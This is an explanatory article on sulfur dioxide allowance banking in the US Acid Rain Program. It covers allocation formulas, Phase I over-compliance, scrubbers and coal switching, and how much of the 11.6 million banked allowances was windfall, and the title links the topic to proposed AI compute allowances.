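# Sulfur dioxide allowance banking in the US Acid Rain Program, and what it implies for AI compute allowances

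## How the Acid Rain Program and its allowances worked

The Acid Rain Program is a US federal program that limits how much sulfur dioxide (SO2) power plants may emit. Congress created it in 1990, its limits took effect in 1995, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) still runs it. It is a cap-and-trade program, which means the government sets a total emissions limit for a whole industry, divides that total into permits called allowances, and lets companies buy and sell them. Each allowance lets its holder emit one ton of SO2.

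A company that does not need all its allowances in a given year may save the rest for later. By the end of 1999, power companies and other holders had saved about 11.6 million allowances, more than EPA issues in a year. Tradable allowances for AI computing, which so far exist only as proposals, would also need a rule on whether holders may save the ones they do not use.

### What Congress wanted to cut

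SO2 comes mostly from power plants that burn fossil fuels, especially coal. In the air it reacts with water and oxygen to form acids, which fall in rain, snow and fog or as dry particles, sometimes hundreds of miles from the smokestack. The acids damage lakes, trees and buildings, and the fine particles harm people's health. EPA put US SO2 emissions at roughly 20 million tons a year in its summary of the 1990 law.

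Congress responded with *Title IV-Acid Deposition Control*, part of the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, which aimed to bring annual SO2 emissions ten million tons below their 1980 level. It also aimed to cut nitrogen oxides, the other main ingredient of acid rain, by about two million tons, but only by limiting the emission rates of certain boilers, without allowances that companies could trade or save. In 1999, boilers under the nitrogen oxide limits emitted 18 percent below the permitted rate, while SO2 emissions were 29 percent below the year's allowances. EPA's *1999 Compliance Report* (2000) suggested that the difference arose because a nitrogen oxide cut made in one year counted for nothing in the next. The comparison is loose, since one limit is a rate and the other a tonnage, and the two pollutants cost different amounts to remove.

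Congress let companies choose how to comply with the SO2 limits. A company could burn lower-sulfur coal, install a scrubber (equipment that removes SO2 from the exhaust), run its cleaner plants more and its dirtier ones less, or buy allowances from someone else.

### Two phases and the cap

Phase I ran from 1995 through 1999. According to EPA's *Acid Rain Program* overview, it covered 263 units that Congress had named individually, at 110 mostly coal-burning plants in 21 eastern and midwestern states. A unit is a single boiler or combustion turbine. Another 182 units joined in 1995 under provisions that let companies bring in plants from outside the list, and that number fell to 125 by 1999.

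Phase II began in 2000 and has no end date. It extended the program to nearly every fossil-fuel unit that serves a generator larger than 25 megawatts. The program covered 2,262 units in 2000, according to EPA's *Acid Rain Program* (2001), and 3,236 units at 1,135 plants by 2023, according to EPA's *Progress Report* (2024).

The cap is the total number of allowances that EPA issues for a year.

| Year | Units covered | Allowances (millions) |
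|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 445 | 8.74 |
| 1996 | 431 | 8.30 |
| 1997 | 423 | 7.15 |
| 1998 | 408 | 6.95 |
| 1999 | 398 | 6.99 |
| 2000 to 2009 | 2,262 (in 2000) | 9.48 a year |
| 2010 onward | 3,236 (in 2023) | 8.95 a year |

Phase I allowances totaled about 38.1 million. The 263 named units together received 5.55 million every year. The annual total fell because bonus allowances came mostly in the first two years and some of the units that had joined dropped out again.

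The cap rose in 2000 even though the limit got tighter, because the allowances now had to cover more than five times as many units. The new cap had three parts: up to 8.90 million allowances a year in basic allocations, 50,000 a year for listed plants in ten states, and up to 530,000 a year in bonus allowances until 2009. When the bonuses ended, the cap fell to 8.95 million, about half of the industry's 1980 emissions. The number of allowances issued in the early years did not exactly match the legal cap. EPA issued 9.97 million for 2000 because one-time credits for earlier cuts and a few smaller items added to the ordinary amount.

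Phase I had no such national ceiling. A coal unit outside the program in 1997 needed no allowances, and its emissions did not count against anyone's limit.

### Who received how many

EPA gave existing units their allowances free of charge. The basic formula, which EPA's *Acid Rain Program SO2 Allowances Fact Sheet* sets out, is

allowances per year = baseline × emission rate ÷ 2,000

The baseline is the average annual heat content of the fuel the unit burned from 1985 through 1987, in millions of British thermal units (mmBtu). The emission rate is 2.5 pounds of SO2 per mmBtu in Phase I and 1.2 pounds in Phase II. Dividing by 2,000 converts pounds to tons.

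A hypothetical unit that burned 20 million mmBtu of coal a year from 1985 to 1987 would receive 20,000,000 × 2.5 ÷ 2,000 = 25,000 allowances a year in Phase I and 20,000,000 × 1.2 ÷ 2,000 = 12,000 a year in Phase II. If it kept burning the same amount of coal, emitting 4 pounds of SO2 per mmBtu, it would emit 40,000 tons a year. It would be 15,000 allowances short each year in Phase I and 28,000 short each year in Phase II.

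The 1.2-pound rate applied to units that had emitted at or above that rate in 1985. Many cleaner coal units instead received allowances based on their own 1985 rate plus 20 percent. If these allocations totaled more than 8.90 million allowances, Congress required EPA to reduce every unit's share proportionally. Units that began operating in 1996 or later receive no allowances and have to buy all they use.

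The formula's most important feature for the history of banking is that it uses only old data. A company's allocation did not change if it burned more or less coal in 1996. Even a closed unit kept its allocation, a rule that remains in the U.S. Code. Each ton of sulfur dioxide a company avoided emitting therefore freed one allowance without reducing its allocation for the next year.

Companies also knew their allocations years in advance. The law itself listed each named unit's Phase I allocation. Unit 1 of the Colbert plant in Alabama was listed at 13,570 allowances a year, which implies a baseline of about 10.9 million mmBtu. EPA withheld 357 of these for auction, leaving the unit 13,213, according to the regulation reprinted in J. J. Keller's *Initial allocations for phase I and phase II* (2022). For Phase II, Congress gave EPA until the end of 1992 to publish a final list, with one revision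 due by June 1998. The list had separate figures for 2000 to 2009 and for 2010 onward. In 1993, a power company could therefore look up roughly what each unit would get in 1995, 2005 and 2015. The owner of the invented unit above would have known seven years ahead that its allocation would drop from 25,000 to 12,000.

### One allowance through a year

Suppose one of the hypothetical unit's 25,000 allowances is dated 1997. EPA records it under its own serial number in an electronic registry, where every unit has an account. The owner can hold it, move it to another of the company's units, or sell it. Anyone may buy it, including other utilities, brokers, environmental groups, and private citizens. The buyer and seller do not have to report the sale to EPA until someone wants to use the allowance to cover emissions. They can trade it before 1997, but no one may use it until then.

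EPA holds back 2.8 percent of each year's allowances and auctions them every spring, which gives the market a public price and new plants a place to buy. The 34th auction took place on March 31, 2026, on the schedule EPA (2026) announced to bidders.

While the unit runs, instruments in its smokestack measure the concentration of SO2 and the flow of gas, and the operator sends hourly figures to EPA every quarter. In 1999 the median SO2 monitor was within 3.0 percent of an independent reference test. When a test shows that a monitor reads systematically low, the rules require an upward correction to its data. To discourage operators from letting monitors fail, Congress required EPA to assume that a unit ran without any pollution control for any period of missing data that the operator cannot account for. Some small oil and gas units may use simpler methods.

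The compliance year ends on December 31. Companies then have a 60-day grace period to buy any allowances they still lack, and the deadline for moving allowances between accounts is March 1. After that date, EPA deducts one allowance from the unit's account for each ton it emitted and permanently retires it. According to EPA's *Acid Rain Program Annual Reconciliation Fact Sheet*, the agency deducts the oldest allowances first unless the company specifies serial numbers. If a unit held 25,000 allowances and emitted 20,000 tons in 1997, it would have 5,000 allowances left, which the owner could use in 1998 or any later year because allowances do not expire.

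A company without enough allowances to cover its emissions pays a fixed penalty for each excess ton and gives up one allowance from a following year for each of those tons. Congress set the penalty at $2,000 and tied it to inflation. It had reached $4,928 for 2024, according to EPA's *Acid Rain Program* (2023) notice, and PRIA's *EPA Hikes Fines for Polluting Power Plants*, a summary of a later notice, gives about $5,200 for 2026. The penalty applies without a trial or a finding of fault. In 2000, six units fell short by a total of 54 tons. Their operators paid 54 × $2,682 = $144,828 and lost 54 allowances for 2001. An allowance cost between $130 and $155 that year, so the penalty per ton was 17 to 21 times the price of an allowance. That ratio helps explain why the shortfall was only 54 tons out of 11.2 million.

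A plant with plenty of allowances must still obey the separate rules that protect local air quality. Congress also wrote that an allowance "does not constitute a property right" and reserved the government's power to limit or cancel it, so anyone who saved allowances for ten years was trusting future governments to honor them.

### Banking, borrowing and abatement

Banking means keeping an unused allowance for a later year, and the stock of kept allowances is the bank. The legal basis is a few words in the definition of an allowance, which authorizes one ton of emissions "during or after a specified calendar year". The arithmetic is simple:

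bank at the end of the year = bank at the start + allowances issued − tons emitted

Congress prohibited borrowing, which would mean using a future year's allowance now, so the bank can never fall below zero. A company that emits more than its allowances cover does give up a later allowance for each excess ton, which resembles a loan, but it also pays a penalty that makes this a very expensive way to borrow.

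Under these two rules, companies can shift emissions to later years but not to earlier ones. EPA does not count carried-over allowances against the annual ceiling, so emissions in a single year can exceed that year's cap, as they did in 2000. As long as companies comply, though, total emissions since 1995 cannot exceed the total number of allowances issued since 1995.

*The efficiency and robustness of allowance banking in the U.S. Acid Rain Program* (Ellerman and Montero, 2005) describes banking as abating more in early periods in order to abate less later. Abatement is the difference between actual emissions and counterfactual emissions, which are what plants would have emitted without the program and can only be estimated. EPA usually compares a year with 1980 or 1990 instead. For example, it reports that the Phase I units emitted 3.37 pounds per mmBtu in 1990 and 1.86 in 1999. Crediting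 that whole fall to the program assumes that the rate would have stayed the same without it.

Marginal abatement cost is the cost of cutting one more ton. It usually rises as a company cuts more, because the company uses its cheapest options first. Suppose the owner of the invented unit can remove 20,000 tons a year, at $150 per ton removed, by switching from coal that emits 4 pounds of SO2 per mmBtu to coal that emits 2. Any further cuts require a scrubber, at $400 per ton removed. If allowances sell for $200, the owner switches coal but doesn't build the scrubber. Other companies compare their own costs with the same $200, so cuts tend to happen where they are cheapest. EPA therefore treats the allowance price as an indicator of the cost of removing the last ton. Because allowances can be banked, the owner can also save money by cutting an extra ton in 1997 and keeping the allowance, if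 it expects prices to be high enough after 2000.

After the switch, the hypothetical unit emits 20,000 tons a year. It banks 5,000 allowances in each year of Phase I, or 25,000 in all. In Phase II it is 8,000 allowances short each year, and the bank covers the shortfall for three years with 1,000 left over. This is banking as Ellerman and Montero describe it, and every saved allowance comes from cutting emissions more than Phase I required.

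But suppose the low-sulfur coal had become so cheap that the owner would have burned mostly that coal anyway, and the unit would have emitted 22,000 tons a year without the program. Abatement is then 2,000 tons a year instead of 20,000. The unit still banks 5,000 allowances a year, and EPA's registry looks the same in both cases, but 3,000 of those allowances would have been spare without any abatement.

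## How utilities cut emissions early in Phase I

Companies left almost a third of their Phase I allowances unused. EPA issued 38.09 million allowances for 1995 through 1999, and the units in the program emitted about 26.4 million tons of SO2. The gap is over-compliance, which means emitting less than the same year's allowances permit. The economists Ellerman and Montero put it at 11.65 million tons, and EPA counted 11.61 million unused allowances after settling the accounts for 1999.

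Ellerman and Montero estimate that the same units would have emitted about 48 million tons without the program, which gives this account for the five years:

| Phase I, 1995 to 1999 | Million tons |
|---|---|
| Estimated emissions without the program | 48 |
| Allowances issued | 38.09 |
| Actual emissions | 26.4 |
| Cuts the cap required (48 − 38.09) | about 10 |
| Unused allowances | 11.65 |
| Total abatement | about 21 |

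By this estimate, companies cut a little more than twice as much as the cap required. The lines do not add up exactly because 48 million is rounded.

Aulisi, Dudek and colleagues (2000) measured over-compliance more narrowly in *From Obstacle to Opportunity*. They worked for Environmental Defense, a nonprofit that had campaigned for the program. They compared emissions with the base allocations alone, excluding bonuses for scrubbers, auctioned allowances and other extras. The plants emitted 7.3 million tons, or 22 percent, less than the base allocations allowed. The remaining 4.3 million or so unused allowances correspond to the extras.

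### The bank year by year

The first official balance appears in EPA's *1996 Compliance Report* (1997), which put the bank at 3,435,789 allowances at the end of 1995. It then grew every year (figures in millions):

| Year | Allowances issued | Tons emitted | Added to the bank | Bank at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 8.74 | 5.30 | 3.44 | 3.44 |
| 1996 | 8.30 | 5.44 | 2.84 | 6.28 |
| 1997 | 7.15 | 5.47 | 1.68 | 7.96 |
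| 1998 | 6.95 | 5.29 | 1.67 | 9.63 |
| 1999 | 6.99 | 4.94 | 1.98 | 11.61 |

The 1997 balance is calculated from that year's allowances and emissions. The other balances come from EPA's accounts, which differ from allowances minus emissions by up to 0.07 million.

More than half of the bank had accumulated by the end of 1996. Emissions hardly changed between 1995 and 1998, so the bank grew fastest in the years when EPA issued the most allowances. Companies left 40 percent of the 1995 allowances unused, but only 23 percent of those for 1997. The share rose to 29 percent in 1999 because emissions fell by about 350,000 tons while the number of allowances stayed almost the same.

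Most of the cut came at the start of Phase I. Gilroy and Zipper (1997), in *The Clean Air Act Acid Rain Program*, compared 1990 and 1995 emissions from 261 of the units that Congress had named. Emissions fell from 8.68 to 4.42 million tons, or 49 percent. In 1999, the named units were still emitting about 4.35 million tons.

### Estimating emissions without the program

Ellerman and Montero used a simple method for the 48 million tons. They assumed that each unit would have kept the emission rate it had in 1993, and multiplied that rate by the fuel the unit really burned in each later year:

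counterfactual emissions = 1993 emission rate × fuel burned that year ÷ 2,000

Suppose the hypothetical unit from the previous section emitted 4 pounds of SO2 per mmBtu in 1993, and burned 22 million mmBtu in 1997 instead of its usual 20 million. Its counterfactual emissions for 1997, at the 1993 rate, are 22,000,000 × 4 ÷ 2,000 = 44,000 tons. After switching to coal that emits 2 pounds per mmBtu, it emits 22,000 tons, so its abatement is 22,000 tons. It needed 19,000 tons of that abatement to bring its emissions down to its 25,000 allowances. The other 3,000 tons leave it with 3,000 unused allowances, which it banks.

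Because the estimate uses actual fuel consumption, it rises and falls with electricity demand. For the units first covered in Phase I, it starts at 9.07 million tons in 1995. Between 1993 and 2002, power plants' fossil fuel use grew by 2.4 percent a year, while the estimate of emissions without the program grew by only 1.63 percent. The method holds each unit's emission rate fixed, so cleaner units must have taken on more than their share of the growth.

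The method's main weakness is that it holds each unit's emission rate at its 1993 level. Low-sulfur western coal had been getting cheaper in the Midwest for reasons unrelated to the program. If that trend would have kept lowering emission rates after 1993 even without the program, the method overstates what plants would have emitted, and so overstates abatement. It could also understate abatement, because any unit that had already switched coal by 1993 to prepare for the program has a 1993 rate that is too low. Ellerman and Montero defend the method by citing earlier statistical work that allowed for trends in emission rates. The two methods gave closely matching results for total emissions.

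A modest error in the counterfactual estimate would change the abatement figure substantially. If true counterfactual emissions were 10 percent lower, at 43.2 million tons, abatement would be 16.8 million tons, and the cap would have required only 5.1 million of it. If they were 10 percent higher, abatement would be 26.4 million tons, and the cap would have required 14.7 million. If they were about 38 million tons, or 21 percent below the estimate, the cap would have required no abatement, and companies would still have had 11.65 million spare allowances.

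The last number is the most reliable because it comes from smokestack monitors and EPA's accounts. "Twice what the cap required" is a reasonable central estimate, but the ratio would be 3.3 in the lower of the two 10 percent cases and 1.8 in the higher one.

Ellerman and Montero found a similar contrast when they simulated companies that minimize their costs over time. Raising or lowering the starting counterfactual by 20 percent moved 1995 abatement between 1.81 and 5.41 million tons, but the number of allowances banked that year stayed between 2.09 and 2.15 million.

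### Scrubbers and low-sulfur coal

Companies had to tell EPA how they would comply by February 1993, a little over two years after the law passed. Gilroy and Zipper grouped the named units by those plans and added up the results for 1995 (tons and allowances in thousands):

| Main method | Units | 1990 emissions | 1995 emissions | 1995 base allowances | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching or blending fuel | 162 | 5,260 | 2,690 | 3,316 | 625 |
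| Installing scrubbers | 27 | 1,631 | 264 | 923 | 659 |
| Obtaining more allowances | 39 | 1,423 | 1,322 | 918 | −405 |
| Relying on earlier controls | 25 | 277 | 147 | 333 | 186 |
| Closing or rebuilding the unit | 8 | 93 | 0.2 | 61 | 61 |
| Total | 261 | 8,683 | 4,424 | 5,551 | 1,126 |

Fuel switching and scrubbers account for more than 90 percent of the fall in emissions. Switching removed more tons, but the 27 units with scrubbers had more allowances left over than the 162 units that switched fuel. The 1.13 million allowances in the last column are a third of the 3.44 million that companies banked in 1995. The rest came from bonus allowances, other extra allowances, and units that had joined the program voluntarily.

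A scrubber leaves a company with so many spare allowances because building one is an all-or-nothing choice, and a scrubber removes nearly all of the SO2. Gilroy and Zipper give the example of coal with 2.5 percent sulfur and 12,000 British thermal units per pound, which produces about 4.2 pounds of SO2 per mmBtu when burned. A scrubber that removes 92 percent leaves about 0.33 pounds, far below the 2.5 pounds used to set Phase I allocations and the 1.2 pounds used for Phase II. With such a scrubber, the hypothetical unit would emit 3,300 tons a year and bank 21,700 of its 25,000 allowances. It would still have 8,700 to spare each year after 2000.

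Scrubbers are expensive to build and run, and they leave behind a lot of solid waste. Gilroy and Zipper calculated a cost of $400 to $500 per ton of SO2 removed, based on a 1992 government survey of utilities. By 1997, people in the industry were quoting $200 to $300 for new scrubbers. Scrubbers also take so long to build that six of the 27 units did not yet have working ones in 1995, and they did not all run for a full year until 1997. Congress had allowed for the delay by setting aside 3.5 million bonus allowances, mostly for 1995 and 1996, to cover units waiting for a scrubber and other units tied to them.

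A company can switch coal quickly and with much less capital. The main cost is the higher price of low-sulfur coal. One ton of the coal in the example above contains 24 mmBtu. If a company replaces coal that emits 4 pounds of SO2 per mmBtu with coal of the same heat content that emits 2, each ton replaced avoids 24 × 2 = 48 pounds of SO2, or 0.024 tons. If the cleaner coal costs $3.60 more per ton, the cut costs $3.60 ÷ 0.024 = $150 per ton of SO2. If the price difference falls to $1.80, the cut costs $75 per ton of SO2. A company that switches is therefore exposed to changes in coal prices but can also take advantage of them.

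The choice of coal depended partly on the boiler. Low-sulfur coal from central Appalachia generally worked in boilers designed for high-sulfur eastern coal. But most of the country's low-sulfur reserves are in the West, and western coal typically contains less heat per ton. It is also dustier and more likely to catch fire by itself, so plants needed better fire protection. Of the 162 units in the switching group, 122 planned to switch mostly or entirely to low-sulfur coal, and the other 40 planned to blend it with local high-sulfur coal.

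Gilroy and Zipper estimated that western coal accounted for about 900,000 of the 2.57 million tons of sulfur dioxide that the switching group cut between 1990 and 1995. Most of the rest came from cleaner coal from the Midwest and the East. Gilroy and Zipper had to assume that each plant's emissions fell in proportion to the sulfur in the coal it bought, because nobody published figures for the coal each unit burned.

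### The split between the two methods

Ellerman and Montero followed the units that stayed in the program from 1995 on, and divided their abatement between the two methods (in millions of tons):

| Year | Switching | Scrubbing | Both methods | Scrubbing's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 2.19 | 1.71 | 3.90 | 44% |
| 1996 | 2.20 | 1.83 | 4.03 | 45% |
| 1997 | 2.29 | 1.92 | 4.21 | 46% |
| 1998 | 2.47 | 1.89 | 4.36 | 43% |
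| 1999 | 2.74 | 1.80 | 4.54 | 40% |
| 2000 | 3.38 | 1.94 | 5.32 | 36% |
| 2001 | 3.27 | 1.99 | 5.26 | 38% |
| 2002 | 3.56 | 1.97 | 5.53 | 36% |

Phase I abatement in this table totals 21.0 million tons, 9.2 million from scrubbing and 11.9 million from switching. These figures use the same counterfactual as the 48 million tons, so they share its uncertainty.

Scrubbing hardly changed after 1997, while switching grew by 63 percent between 1995 and 2002. The largest jump, 0.64 million tons, came in 2000, when the limit tightened. Allowance prices help explain the pattern. When companies were planning, an industry study forecast that allowances would cost about $250 in Phase I, so a scrubber at $200 to $300 per ton could look worthwhile. But the price was about $150 in late 1994 and fell below $70 in early 1996. By then companies had already paid for their scrubbers, so they had good reason to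 keep running them as long as running costs were low enough.

A switch to low-sulfur coal was easier to reverse. EPA examined the largest emissions increases between 1995 and 1996 and found several units that had run more and also burned higher-sulfur coal, because both the coal and the allowances had become cheaper. Emissions from the 263 named units rose by about 315,000 tons that year. Some companies had less freedom to switch back because they had signed multiyear contracts for low-sulfur coal before the program began, expecting its price to rise.

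Ellerman and Montero think that companies had originally planned even more switching in 1995, by one or even two million tons, and dropped those plans as prices fell. They infer this, since nobody recorded the cancelled plans. They also estimate that with perfect foresight companies would have relied on scrubbers for about 35 percent of their cuts, instead of about 45 percent. If so, the mistaken price forecast led companies to build some scrubbers too early. It is harder to tell whether it also made the bank too large.

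### Five plants in 1999

EPA published the 1999 accounts of every unit. Adding up the units at five large plants gives these totals:

| Plant | Main method | Allowances for 1999 | Tons emitted | Difference | Left in the plant's accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumberland, Tennessee | Scrubbers | 240,482 | 15,921 | 224,561 | 465,376 |
| Gavin, Ohio | Scrubbers | 228,242 | 15,246 | 212,996 | 29,515 |
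| Bowen, Georgia | Lower-sulfur coal | 247,881 | 140,154 | 107,727 | 354,381 |
| Labadie, Missouri | Lower-sulfur coal | 150,016 | 38,781 | 111,235 | 8,779 |
| Baldwin, Illinois | Additional allowances | 141,391 | 245,244 | −103,853 | 3,627 |

The Cumberland plant, owned by the federal Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), was the only plant in Tennessee with Phase I scrubbers, and it kept burning high-sulfur coal. In 1995 it bought 8.6 million tons of coal with an average sulfur content of 2.83 percent, enough to produce almost 490,000 tons of SO2 if all the sulfur had gone up the smokestack. In 1999 the plant emitted 15,921 tons and used about one in fifteen of its allowances for the year. TVA kept the rest in the plant's own accounts, which ended the year with enough to cover 29 more years of emissions at the 1999 level. Some of that surplus came from the bonus allowances, about 510,000 in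 all, that TVA received as a reward for choosing scrubbers.

The Bowen and Labadie plants had no scrubbers. None of Missouri's Phase I units had scrubbers, and six plants there bought 87 percent of their coal from the West in 1995. Gilroy and Zipper attributed those six plants' entire 385,000-ton cut in emissions to that coal. Labadie's emissions then fell by another third, from 57,597 tons in 1998 to 38,781 in 1999, although some of that drop may have come from running the plant less.

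Georgia's plants bought little or no western coal, so Bowen probably used cleaner coal from the East. Bowen emitted more than three times as much as Labadie in 1999, but it started with many more allowances, and the two plants had similar numbers left over that year.

Baldwin also lacked scrubbers, and its emissions were far above its allocation. Its owner had to find more than 100,000 additional allowances for 1999, even though the plant had cut its emissions by 14 percent from the year before.

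The last column of the table does not reliably show how much each plant saved, because owners could move allowances out of a plant's accounts at any time. Labadie had 111,235 surplus allowances from 1999 alone, but its accounts held only 8,779 after EPA made its deductions. American Electric Power had also moved most of the surplus out of its Gavin plant's accounts. The company owned dirtier plants too, including Kammer in West Virginia, which emitted 104,231 tons in 1999 against an allocation of 54,127.

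At the end of 1999, 6.75 million of the program's 11.61 million banked allowances (58 percent) were outside the accounts of the Phase I units. Some were in general accounts, which any company or private citizen could open, and others belonged to units that would not need allowances until 2000. Utilities in North and South Carolina, which had no Phase I units, had acquired about 700,000 allowances by early 1996.

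## Surplus allowances that did not come from extra cuts

EPA's accounts record who held the 11.6 million banked allowances at the end of 1999, but not why those allowances were spare. Some were spare because companies cut emissions sooner than the cap required (the early-reduction surplus), and others for reasons unrelated to cuts the program caused (the windfall surplus). A company can use either kind to cover a ton of SO2 in any later year, but only the early-reduction surplus represents pollution that the program prevented in the 1990s.

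For a single unit, the windfall is the part of its allocation that it would not have needed even without the program:

windfall = allowances − counterfactual emissions

The hypothetical unit that would have emitted 22,000 tons anyway banked 5,000 allowances each year, and 3,000 of them did not come from extra cuts. By the same test, Phase I as a whole had no such windfall, because total allowances were about 10 million below estimated emissions without the program.

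But the test takes the 38.09 million allowances as given. Basic allocations came to only 5.55 million a year, so EPA issued more than 10 million of these allowances as extras, some of them to units that did not need them. In 1995 the extras were so large that the cap required a cut of only about 0.33 million tons, while companies cut about 3.9 million. It is more useful to ask how much smaller the bank would have been without each source of windfall if companies had made the same deliberate cuts.

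### Low-sulfur coal that was getting cheaper anyway

After the government deregulated railroad rates in the 1980s, it became much cheaper to ship low-sulfur coal to the Midwest from the Powder River Basin in northeast Wyoming. Many midwestern plants switched from local high-sulfur coal because the western coal now made economic sense. The 263 units that Congress named for Phase I burned about as much fuel in 1993 as in 1985, but their emissions fell from 9.30 to 7.58 million tons.

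*The declining trend in sulfur dioxide emissions*, an earlier article by the two economists who made the 48 million ton estimate, concluded that this decline was largely unrelated to the program. Montero and Ellerman (1998), in *Explaining low sulfur dioxide allowance prices*, found that coal-fired units emitted 2.17 million tons less in 1993 than they would have at their 1985 emission rates. They attributed 92 percent of that, or 2.0 million tons, to western coal. The program accounted for the rest, mainly through federally funded clean-coal projects and state laws that required early compliance.

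Burtraw and Swift (1996) argued in *A New Standard of Performance* that the program itself had encouraged railroads to invest, because it gave power companies a reason to buy low-sulfur coal. Between 1990 and 1994, use of low-sulfur coal rose by 28 percent while its price fell by 9 percent. If Burtraw and Swift are right, the program caused some of the apparent windfall.

The timing is consistent with both explanations. Emissions from the named units fell by 0.62 million tons between 1985 and 1990, which can hardly have been a response to a law that Congress passed in late 1990. They fell by another 1.10 million tons between 1990 and 1993, when railroads and power companies knew that the limits were coming. Montero and Ellerman accept that the program may have stimulated some of the investment, so 2.0 million tons is probably a high estimate of the decline that would have happened without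 it.

Cheaper coal greatly reduced the cuts that the named units had to make, but on average it did not create spare allowances by itself. In 1993 the units still emitted 3.45 pounds of SO2 per mmBtu, well above the 2.5 pounds used to set their allocations. Their emissions exceeded their later annual allocation by 3.75 million tons in 1985 and by only 2.03 million tons in 1993. Almost half of the required cut had happened before the program started, so companies could bank more of the allowances that their later cuts freed.

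Some of the decline continued after 1993, and the 48 million ton estimate includes that part as abatement. Montero and Ellerman classified 425,000 tons of the 1995 cuts, or 11 percent, as fuel switching at no identifiable cost, and 87 percent of that came from Powder River Basin coal. Companies would probably have made most of those switches anyway. If the same amount recurred in every year of Phase I, the total was about 2.1 million tons.

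### Units that joined voluntarily

The Substitution Provision of the 1990 law let a company that owned a named unit bring its other units into Phase I early, where they received allowances and had to follow the same rules. Congress wanted to lower costs. For example, a company that could remove a ton of SO2 for $150 at a named unit or $55 at a unit outside the program could bring in the outside unit and make the cut there.

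The difficulty was deciding how many allowances to give the new units. Ideally each would receive exactly its counterfactual emissions, but EPA had to write the rule years in advance from old data. It multiplied the unit's 1985 to 1987 fuel use by the lowest of four emission rates:

- the actual rate in 1985
- the legal limit in 1985
- the higher of the actual rates in 1989 and 1990
- the strictest limit for 1995 to 1999 that was already law in November 1990

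The original rule used only the two 1985 rates. EPA tightened it after environmental groups complained that units would receive allowances they did not need. Even the tighter rule did not account for drops in emissions after 1990.

Owners knew which of their units had become cleaner, and they could choose which ones to enter. Economists call this problem adverse selection. Montero (1999), in *Voluntary Compliance with Market-Based Environmental Policy*, tested for it with data from 1995. He identified 620 eligible units, of which 182 joined, including seven that came in under a related provision. Their emissions had moved in the opposite direction from those of the units that stayed out (thousands of tons):

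| Year | 182 units that joined | 438 eligible units that stayed out |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 1,377 | 2,104 |
| 1990 | 1,272 | 2,386 |
| 1993 | 973 | 2,505 |
| 1995 | 853 | 2,884 |

In Montero's model of the decision to join, an average coal-fired unit had a 32 percent chance of joining. If the excess of its allocation over its counterfactual emissions, relative to its size, was one standard deviation above average, the chance rose to 84 percent. Owners also brought in units that could cut emissions cheaply, and units that would avoid stricter nitrogen oxide limits if they joined by January 1995.

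The units that joined received 1,329,000 allowances for 1995 and emitted 853,000 tons, which left 476,000 allowances unused. To estimate how many of these were windfall, Montero used data on 1,852 units to predict what each unit's emission rate would have been if it had not joined. The prediction took into account the unit's 1993 rate, its distance from the Powder River Basin, whether it had a scrubber, and state limits. He multiplied the predicted rate by the fuel the unit burned in 1995.

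This gave counterfactual emissions of about 1,079,000 tons. By that estimate, 226,000 of the unused allowances came from real cuts and about 250,000 were a windfall, equal to 7 percent of all the allowances companies banked that year. Montero's 95 percent range for the real cuts was 74,000 to 378,000 tons, which implies a windfall of 98,000 to 402,000 allowances.

The result also assumes that 1993 was the last year before the program affected these units. If their emissions were already falling faster than those of other units, Montero would have credited the provision with cuts that would have happened anyway, and the true windfall would be larger. He checked for such a trend between 1988 and 1993 and did not find one.

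The provision still saved companies money. Montero estimated that the cheaper cuts saved $16.7 million and that the excess allowances saved another $32.3 million by replacing cuts elsewhere. But companies would also emit 250,000 extra tons of SO2 later. At $300 a ton, with the emissions in 2000 and an 8 percent discount rate, the harm came to $51 million, for a net loss of about $2 million. Given the uncertainty in the estimates, the result ranged from a loss of $25 million to a gain of $21 million, so the provision roughly broke even. With EPA's much higher estimate of the harm, $2,326 a ton, the loss would be several hundred million dollars.

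Montero and Ellerman assumed about the same excess for each year of Phase I, and preliminary 1996 data gave similar results. Over five years that comes to about 1.25 million allowances.

### Bonus allowances for scrubbers

Congress also gave extra allowances to companies that built scrubbers. The aim was to reduce the harm to states that produced high-sulfur coal, because a plant with a scrubber could keep burning it, according to the Resources article *Trading Emissions to Clean the Air*. EPA issued 1.35 million of these allowances for 1995, 1.34 million for 1996, 0.27 million for 1997 and 0.18 million for 1998, according to figures compiled in *Program Design and Enforcement in Two Market-Based Programs*. Aulisi and colleagues put the Phase I total at 3.3 million.

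The bonuses were meant to cover emissions while a company waited for its scrubber, but a company whose scrubber was ready early could bank them. Suppose the hypothetical unit would emit 40,000 tons a year without a scrubber, and receives 15,000 bonus allowances for 1995 in addition to its usual 25,000. If the scrubber runs from January, the unit emits 3,300 tons and banks 36,700 allowances. Without the bonus it would remove the same amount of SO2 but bank only 21,700. Aulisi and colleagues left the bonuses out of their main comparison partly for this reason.

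The extra 15,000 allowances are a windfall only if the company would have built the scrubber anyway. Ellerman and Montero found that nearly all of the units with new scrubbers received bonuses, but that the allowances freed by the scrubbers themselves were worth far more. For example, the hypothetical unit would receive 30,000 bonus allowances over two years, while its scrubber would cut emissions by 36,700 tons every year it ran.

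Even so, the bonuses probably changed some decisions. Scrubbers cost an average of $267 per ton of SO2 removed, with a range of $186 to $773 at individual plants, and the leading forecast of the 1995 allowance price was $273. An average scrubber therefore looked only just worth building, and the bonus could have led a company to build one if its costs were close to the forecast price. The Resources article argued that the bonus encouraged scrubbers even where they were not the cheapest option.

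### The size of the windfall

The three sources can be added up, with each figure for 1995 carried forward where there is no better estimate:

| Part of the bank | Million allowances |
|---|---|
| Scrubber bonuses | 3.3 |
| Emissions that kept falling after 1993 because of cheaper coal | 2.1 |
| Excess allowances for voluntary units | 1.25 |
| Remainder: early-reduction surplus | 5.0 |
| Total bank | 11.65 |

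By these figures, about 57 percent of the bank was windfall. If every scrubber had depended on its bonus, the 3.3 million bonus allowances would count as early reductions, and the windfall would fall to about 29 percent. The true share is probably between the two, but the figures for coal and voluntary units are rough because they assume that every year resembled 1995.

The table leaves out the decline in emissions before 1993. Without that decline, the named units would have emitted about 1.7 million more tons a year, or 8.6 million over Phase I. If companies had made no additional cuts to compensate, the bank would have been only about 3 million allowances. But allowances would have been more expensive, so companies would have cut more. Simple subtraction therefore exaggerates how much the earlier decline added to the bank.

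### Allowance prices from 1993 to 1996

A windfall makes allowances cheaper. If companies need to remove less sulfur to stay under the cap, they can rely on their cheapest options, and the last ton they remove costs less.

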